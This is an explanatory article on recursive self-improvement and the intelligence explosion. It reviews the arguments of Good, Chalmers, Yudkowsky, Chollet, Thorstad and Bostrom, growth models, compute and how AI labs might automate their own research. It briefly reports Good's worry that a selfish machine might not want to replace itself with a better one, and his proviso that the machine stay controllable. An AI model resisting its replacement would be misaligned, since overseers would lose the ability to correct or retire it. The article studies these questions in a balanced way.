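# Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion: how it could begin and what would govern it

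## What do recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Some researchers think it could lead to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-driven research makes years of progress in months or less. Others expect the process to stall, or to modestly speed up progress that was already fast. Some of this disagreement is only about words, because people mean quite different things by both terms.

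The idea predates the terms for it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to 1959 and to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Turing had remarked in 1951 that once machine thinking started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea the wording that people still quote. An ultraintelligent machine, for Good, is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us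 how to keep it under control". (Good skipped some premises on the way to "unquestionably"; the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out step by step in 2010.)

Writers who quote the passage often leave out the proviso, as a Gizmodo piece points out. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Earlier, Good (1962) had worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict.

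### Where the terms come from, and how people use them now

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call its origin unclear, but credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, with popularising and plausibly coining it in work of 2001 and 2008. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, and expected "recursive self-enhancement" to carry it to superintelligence very quickly. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, his post of 1 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, argued that a process good at improving other processes, when applied to itself, should either flatline or "FOOM" (improve explosively), with almost no chance of progress at anything like a human pace.

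On this view, self-improvement is recursive when an agent improves its ability to improve. LessWrong's entry on *Recursive self improvement* says that such an agent gains more from each step than from the one before, whereas an agent that only improves itself makes steady gains.

The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" has become looser. The seed AI was a program that modified itself, whereas today's developers mostly use one model to help make another. In a note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, roughly distinguish three uses of the term. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk have applied it to any feedback from AI to AI development. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, in which the percentage gained each year keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic,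 reserve it for an AI system that can develop its own successor with full autonomy.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ widely. If any feedback counts, it has been going on for years, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that a definition this loose would fit almost any technology in human history. If only a fully autonomous developer counts, it has not happened; "We are not there yet", Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which collects definitions since Good, shows Clark using both a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI laboratories starts to compound.

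The technical literature also uses terms loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticizes the use of words like "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" for very different goals, from getting a model to revise its own answer to building a system that conducts AI research.

The term "intelligence explosion" has the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This can happen in a simple mathematical model. If capability doubles in one year, again in the next six months, again in the next three, and so on, it doubles infinitely many times within two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, calls this singular growth and expresses doubt that anyone in the field literally expects it. Something would interrupt the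 growth before capabilities reached infinity. The essay also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define the term more practically, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. If AI research made ten years' progress in six months and then levelled off, that would be an intelligence explosion under their definition but not under the infinite-capability one. The difference would probably not matter to a government trying to cope with those six months.

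From here on, "recursive self-improvement" has its wide sense of AI systems helping to make better AI systems, however much of the work people still do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it the same way, and includes cases where the gains soon fade. "Intelligence explosion" means years of progress in months or less, and "singular growth" means growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model. "Self-sustaining acceleration", a term from Cunningham and colleagues, means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input.

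The wide sense is useful because it treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Cunningham quotes milestones proposed by Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", AI systems could just barely keep a field going if all the people left. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the field more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", the field would go faster without the people. Parity is close to what others call the crossover, when a system contributes more to its own improvement than the people working on it do.

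### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Work on one starts when researchers suspect that a different network design, a better set of training texts or a new learning procedure would help. Testing every idea at full size would take too much computing, so they try ideas on smaller models and extrapolate. The extrapolation can fail, because small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at frontier scale. Even with smaller models, testing takes most of the computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the other 90% for training that did not directly shape a released product.

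The training run, also called pretraining, comes next and can take three months or more. A model consists of an enormous set of numbers called weights, and during the run a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model predicts its training data better.

Post-training turns the text-predictor into something that does useful work. One method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) outlines how it works. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and when an attempt succeeds, further training makes that kind of text more likely.

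Finally, the developer deploys the model, increasingly as an agent, which means it runs inside software that lets it execute code, read the results and continue for many steps. If the agent's task is to write experiment code or propose the next idea to test, the development process becomes a loop, because the model it produced is now one of its inputs.

Every stage uses compute (computing power). Training compute is used to make a model, experimental compute to test ideas, and inference compute to run a finished model, including as a researcher. The same chips can often do any of these jobs but not all at once, so a laboratory that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas.

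Progress also comes from using compute better. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed 3,000 chips for a month, and this year's reach the same level with 1,000 chips in the same time, efficiency has tripled. One simple measure, used by Cunningham and colleagues, is the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

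Other measures in the same paper give different results. One estimate puts the gain in pretraining at threefold a year, while two estimates for the whole development process are 3.5-fold and tenfold. A hundredfold gain would take nearly four years at 3.5-fold a year, but only two at tenfold. Estimates for models since 2024 are especially uncertain because there is little public data on how much compute went into them.

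Researchers often multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute and call the product effective compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year. This calculation assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, but some evidence suggests that efficiency gains are larger at the frontier, at about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold for small models.

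AI can become more efficient without becoming more intelligent. Several models of the feedback loop assume that AI can already do research as well as people can, and track only how efficiently it runs. In these models, a given stock of chips supplies a growing amount of AI labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but they don't get cleverer.

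### How researchers measure capability

It is hard to measure whether AI progress is speeding up. Two common measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. The index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single number. The time horizon rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes.

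Both measures have flaws. The index has no natural unit, so it can rank models but does not define "twice as capable". Cunningham and colleagues have to convert it before they can do any arithmetic with it, and some of their intermediate figures depend on their choice to take its exponential. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes time-horizon readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

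Salvaggio argues that benchmarks favour problems with automatically checkable answers, which are also the problems that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models to solve. He grants that the gains are real and that writing code is a checkable task, but says the gains need not carry over to the other abilities that self-improvement would require. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion much more seriously than he does, also concede that success on benchmarks may not translate into real-world productivity.

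Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capability, which is skill at finding better algorithms, from broad capability, which is skill at the tasks the wider economy needs. In the model, only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. AI's skill at improving AI could therefore accelerate without a similar acceleration in its skill at medicine or law, and a single index of capability might not distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration.

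### Three feedback loops

AI can improve AI by way of different things, and the differences matter for speed. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code behind AI systems, on a fixed stock of chips. In the chip-design loop, AI helps to design better chips, so that each one does more calculation. In the production loop, AI helps to build more chips and more data centres to put them in.

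The production loop depends on money as much as on engineering. More capable models bring in revenue or investment, which the developer spends on compute to build still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening inside individual AI firms, even if its effect on the whole economy is still small.

The software loop is the fastest because a new model is a file that its developer can put to work on research almost immediately, on chips that are already running. A better chip design cannot help until a factory has made the chips, and a new data centre takes land, power and construction crews. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, and because AI systems seem to be improving quickly at AI research, which is mostly digital work with many clear measures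 of success.

A loop's generation time is how long it takes to go around once. For software it is short but not zero, because a training run can last three months or more. Some gains do not need a new run. Developers can keep improving the same model through post-training, and faster code for running a model immediately gets more work from the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear how far such shortcuts can go.

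The software loop, however, is limited to the gains that existing chips allow. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if testing ideas takes more compute than the laboratory has, the total improvement can be small even if each cycle is quick.

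## Is the classic argument for an intelligence explosion sound?

Good's argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person can.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

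The argument holds through step 4, provided people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it was the best they could do. As a better designer than people, the machine can improve on their best work, which is the machine itself.

Step 5 does not follow from the first four steps, which don't establish how large the second improvement is compared with the first, or how much harder it is to find. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last, and improvements can continue forever while their total stays small. Good also infers what the machines would do from what they could do. And he starts with a machine that is already far more capable than people, without explaining how anyone would build it.

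### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to fill these gaps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
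3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive within the sum of those periods.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thinks years would also be a reasonable guess for the later steps, since AI+ would run on fast hardware, but the argument as stated doesn't depend on that. So someone could accept the whole argument without expecting an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress happening in months.

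Every step also assumes no "defeaters", meaning things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, lack of inclination and active prevention. He doesn't count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty.

He offers two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

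Premise 2 depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

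Premise 3 restates Good's step 5, but Chalmers supplies the reasoning that Good left out. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio. If it can create a system that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, and each new system can do the same, enough repetitions lead to AI++. This works only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and says that denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument.

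### Steady gains and shrinking gains

Suppose a machine has an intelligence of 1, on a scale where ratios are meaningful. In one case, each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. In the other, which Chalmers gives as an example of diminishing returns, the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
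|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.214 |

With steady gains, intelligence doubles by the eighth generation and passes a hundred times its starting level at the forty-ninth. If the gains halve each generation, it levels off at about 1.214 times the starting level. The percentages 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20%, so compounding them can't give more than $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.221. Every machine in the halving column is better than the one that designed it, so Good's step 4 holds every time, yet there is no explosion.

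Gains can also shrink without intelligence ever reaching a ceiling. If the nth generation's gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence eventually passes any given level, but it takes about 620 generations to double. Predicting what will happen therefore requires knowing how fast returns diminish, not only that they do.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between people. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important.

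In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this example is weak evidence because it is one data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

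Chalmers's partial answer is that the thesis need only hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. That makes the thesis easier to believe, but the example of Turing is no better evidence for 49 generations than for infinitely many.

Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs some ability that can be used to increase itself, as programming might be if an AI that programs well can write one that programs better. It also needs the other abilities we care about to rise with that one. If scientific skill and the rest don't rise with programming skill, the explosion is mostly limited to programming.

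He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or the AI+ might decide not to build a successor. When he raised the possibility of prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try it, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. He claims only a prima facie case for an explosion.

### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns

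Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reframes the gap in Good's argument as a question about returns on investment, asking how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it puts some thinking into improving the way it thinks.

Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky uses the reaction as a simple example of a process with a threshold, and says explicitly that he isn't arguing by analogy.

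If k for self-improvement is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". This would happen if each equal step in performance took exponentially more computing. For example, if the return on an investment is its natural logarithm, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908, and adding those to its investment raises the return only to 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, which has already been growing roughly exponentially for decades. If k is well above 1, and the AI can reinvest quickly without waiting for new chip factories, there is an explosion.

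Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout our ancestors' history, yet it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but thinks that a more careful one reaches roughly the same conclusion.) So further gains in intelligence didn't become drastically harder to find. Evolution made steady progress even though natural selection didn't get much better at improving brains as they got smarter. A self-improving AI would get better at improving itself, so its progress should accelerate.

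His second argument is based on brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and leave the energy for other uses. But our ancestors' brains grew, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. The increase was also far less than a hundredfold, which counts against the idea that large gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware.

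It's unclear how much of this carries over to AI. Yudkowsky admits that the brain-size argument shows that returns existed but reveals very little about how large they were. He also expects the difficulty curve for evolution to differ from the one for engineers. And the evidence stops at the human level, whereas an explosion needs good returns beyond it. He replies that there's no known reason for difficulty to rise sharply at that point, and that people are poorly designed for much of what they now do; most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, for example.

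Perhaps the hardest objection for Yudkowsky is that human success came from a gain that can happen only once. Humans outdo chimpanzees partly because there are more of us, and because language lets us accumulate knowledge over generations. If gaining that ability was a threshold, AI can't cross it again. Yudkowsky replies that we may have only just crossed it. People pass on skills slowly and badly, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill from one system to another. The printing press improved the sharing of knowledge long after language appeared, and the returns were enormous. This is a good reason to doubt that the gains are over, but it doesn't give a value for k.

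### Chollet's objections

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.)

Chollet argues that all intelligence is specialized for particular situations, so general intelligence doesn't exist. In his view, human intelligence is suited to being human, just as an octopus's is suited to being an octopus. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems.

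Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem seems decisive. "All possible problems" includes a vast number with no pattern, where a thousand heads in a row are no guide to the next toss. But our world has patterns, and in such a world some methods are more general than others. For example, you can predict the chance of heads by taking the number of heads so far plus one and dividing by the number of tosses so far plus two. This rule does well with a fair coin and with almost any biased one. A person can use it and also notice when a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, which the rule alone would miss.

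Chollet makes the point better, without the theorem. A brilliant child born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few intellectual challenges, and people with exceptional IQs today don't take over the world. What a mind can do depends on its culture and tools, so a superhuman brain in our world might not achieve much more than a clever person.

Yudkowsky answers that humans are very alike, and that you couldn't have predicted the Moon landing by studying the cleverest chimpanzees. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself in three days to play the board game Go far better than any human, without studying human games. The best human performance therefore isn't a ceiling, but Go is a favourable example because the program can play itself over and over and learn at once who won. AI researchers may need expensive experiments to find out whether an idea works. Chollet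 is right that intelligence needs something to learn from. Yudkowsky accepts this, but objects that needing some experience doesn't mean needing thirty years of it.

Chollet's other main objection is that recursive self-improvement has already happened without causing an explosion. Civilisation uses its tools to build better tools. Science has far more people and money than it once had, yet he reckons its progress is roughly linear. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he agrees that self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing", but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a similar example from the writer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, so better chips help it design better ones, and this has led to continued growth but no abrupt explosion.

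Yudkowsky replies with a graph of world output, which has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's claim that recursively self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, but ordinary economic growth is exponential without being an explosion. Yudkowsky mostly agrees that scientific progress hasn't sped up lately, and he blames bureaucracy, an explanation that is convenient for his argument.

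Yudkowsky's stronger reply is that one part of civilisation's loop, the human brain, has never improved. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything else. Faster chips didn't make Intel's engineers think faster. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, but whose experiments run at the same speed. Progress might then be only 50 times faster. The 50 is a guess, but to answer the argument, Chollet would need to show that the other bottlenecks would keep progress close to its old pace.

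### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours, and he thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. That standard seems fair here, but the case for several years of progress in a few months doesn't have to meet it, because it involves much less growth.

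Thorstad's best-supported reason for doubting the argument is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with AI ones wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the easier ideas would already have been found.

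All of this can be true and progress can still accelerate. A standard economic model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies to AI, shows how:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, $L$ is research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth rate $\dot{A}/A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$.

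So each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, growth gets about 15% faster with every doubling. Swap the two numbers and it gets about 13% slower. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Thorstad's evidence on drugs and chips shows that $\beta$ is above zero in those fields, but to rule out acceleration he would need $\beta$ to be at least as large as $\lambda$ in AI research. (Strictly, this is a labour explosion and not the one that Good had in mind.)

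Thorstad's next worry is bottlenecks. If you can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as you like, but the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. This is a serious obstacle to intelligence growing without limit, but much less of one to an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, since a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI progress into one.

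Nobody disputes that physical limits must stop growth somewhere, and Thorstad notes that transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom. But Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence, and a limit far above us would leave plenty of room for growth.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

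Part of this depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are the usual measure of players' strength in chess and Go, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that if the argument for an explosion works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. But Thorstad can fairly ask proponents to choose a scale and show that gains on it improve the ability to do AI research.

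Thorstad is most convincing against Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom models the speed of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further gain takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, citing the doubling of computer capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. But effort wasn't constant, as the eighteenfold fall in research productivity shows. Thorstad's correction removes Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. In the economic model, growth can speed up even while each gain takes more effort, so long as research labour grows quickly enough.

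### What is left of the argument

AI researchers are also divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The sample was not random. The interviewers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 came through personal connections or recommendations.

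An intelligence explosion is possible, but nobody has proved that it will happen, so Good was wrong to write "unquestionably". Chollet didn't show that an explosion is impossible, and Thorstad doesn't claim to. Whether one happens depends on how much extra research a better AI can do and how much harder the next improvement is to find, both of which people can try to measure.

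## How could a group of people start the process?

A group starts recursive self-improvement when it builds something that does part of the group's research, then uses the gains to build a better version. Working together, however well, isn't enough. A laboratory can get a hundred researchers' worth of extra work by hiring a hundred people or by building a model that does as much. But if it builds the model and puts some of that extra work into improving it, the next version may do the work of two hundred.

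Collaboration still affects the speed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives writing, printing and digital networks as examples of ways to keep and share knowledge so that people needn't redo each other's work. For self-improvement, the paper requires each system to help build one that is better at making the next improvement, either because it needs less work for a similar gain or because it gains more from the same resources. This has to continue from one system to the next. The term's wider sense covers any AI help with building better AI, so it includes a chatbot that saves its developers an hour a day, which wouldn't necessarily pass the paper's test.

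*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through a mixture of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, rather than a single program. It also warns that more AI in the mixture doesn't by itself show that a sustained process is under way.

People have tried or proposed three ways to start the process: giving a team better tools for making tools, writing a program that rewrites itself, and handing a large laboratory's work over to its own models one task at a time.

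### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, proposed the first of these in 1962. *Augmenting Human Intellect* set out his plan to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, beginning with programming. The people who built the tools would be the first to use them, so each improvement would help them make the next. He called this bootstrapping.

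Engelbart's team was very inventive. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But no runaway improvement followed. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2008 exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), observes that the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

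*Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group, gives an example of how weak such a loop can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would be strong only if the product did a large share of the work of improving itself.

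Engelbart's *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002) describes producing knowledge as a group activity in which computers extend what people can do rather than replace them. That limits the loop, since a person has to be at the computer for the work to continue. But an AI agent can carry on with an experiment while its user is asleep, and a laboratory with enough chips can run a thousand copies of the agent.

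### The seed AI

A team could build a seed AI, an idea of Yudkowsky's from 2001. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an artificial general intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. It might begin with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds. The team would only have to write a first version good enough to start improving itself.

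A small group could start the process. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage in which Hanson, who doubts the scenario, describes a single AI system and a small supporting team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale". In this scenario, they find one big innovation in software architecture and quickly pull ahead.

The beginning is the difficult part, because a program with minimal intelligence has to be clever enough to improve whatever makes it clever. Otherwise its changes will break it, or make it faster without making it better at finding further changes. Programmers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves, but none has led to an intelligence explosion.

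The leading AI companies don't work like this either. A modern model's abilities are mostly in its weights, so rewriting its source code wouldn't be enough to make a much better one. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier AI companies are also deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. A small team could still have the decisive idea, but it would probably need somebody else's data centre to test it.

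### Handing over a laboratory's work

A large laboratory can start the process without deciding to, by adopting tools that its researchers find useful. At first a model finishes the line of code that a researcher is typing. Later it writes whole programs from a description. Then it sets up an experiment, runs it, reads the results and fixes what went wrong. In the last stage, it would choose the research questions and decide which of them get the chips.

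Laboratories are well past the first stages. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at the leading companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all of their coding. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball judged that models were arguably better at coding than many human researchers. He considered them less reliable at experiments lasting several days, and said they often failed completely to come up with interesting hypotheses. He expects the allocation of compute to be much harder to automate than coding, because it depends partly on office politics. A researcher with a new idea may spend months recruiting colleagues and persuading managers.

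Ball doubts that AI has to reach the last stage to matter. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small gains within current methods and 200 for new ones. Much of both groups' work is software engineering. If a brilliant researcher supplies an idea, many automated junior staff can test a large number of variations on it.

It is unclear how much this would help. Ball cites a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a laboratory's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year. If having ten times as many researchers multiplied that gain by ten, algorithms would become 40 times as efficient each year, which Ball thinks is unlikely. If people have already been finding most of the practical improvements, the yearly gain might rise only to 4.8 times.

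AI has also begun to do the later stages, though unevenly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

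The share of tasks a laboratory hands over to AI is a poor guide to how strongly each system improves the next. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses the term "operational closure" for the fraction of the potential gain that gets through testing, training and deployment into the next system. A laboratory that automates nearly everything can still have low closure if most of the output fails evaluation or never reaches the next system. Closure can also be high with many people still involved, if they check and use the AI's work efficiently.

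### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how the work of improving an AI passes from people to the AI itself. In his model, the speed of improvement equals the effort applied, which he calls "optimisation power", divided by recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, and they supply more as the system becomes impressive enough to attract interest and investment. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions". A smarter system then puts more effort into its own improvement, which makes it smarter still.

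Bostrom also gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low near the human level. A single missing insight might be holding back a system that is otherwise ready. An AI that could read well might quickly absorb the internet's content, and its owners could buy far more hardware. He concludes that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't rule out decades.

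Grace finds this case weak because she thinks developers would probably have used up the easy sources of improvement before their systems reached human level. She seems to have been right about two of them. Developers trained their models on vast amounts of internet text and bought huge numbers of chips well before those models could do a researcher's whole job.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and its AI systems do as much useful research as another 50. If the number of researchers stayed the same and the AI contribution doubled every six months, the AI systems would contribute more than the people after a little over two years, which would be the crossover.

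| Month | AI labour (in researchers) | People and AI together | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,050 | 5% |
| 12 | 200 | 1,200 | 17% |
| 24 | 800 | 1,800 | 44% |
| 26 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 | 50% |
| 36 | 3,200 | 4,200 | 76% |
| 48 | 12,800 | 13,800 | 93% |

Crossover comes when $50 \times 2^{t/6} = 1000$, where $t$ is in months, which gives $t = 6\log_2 20$, or about 26 months. Total research labour rises by only 71% in the first two years and more than sevenfold in the next two. The total rises smoothly through month 26, so nobody in the laboratory would notice anything special then.

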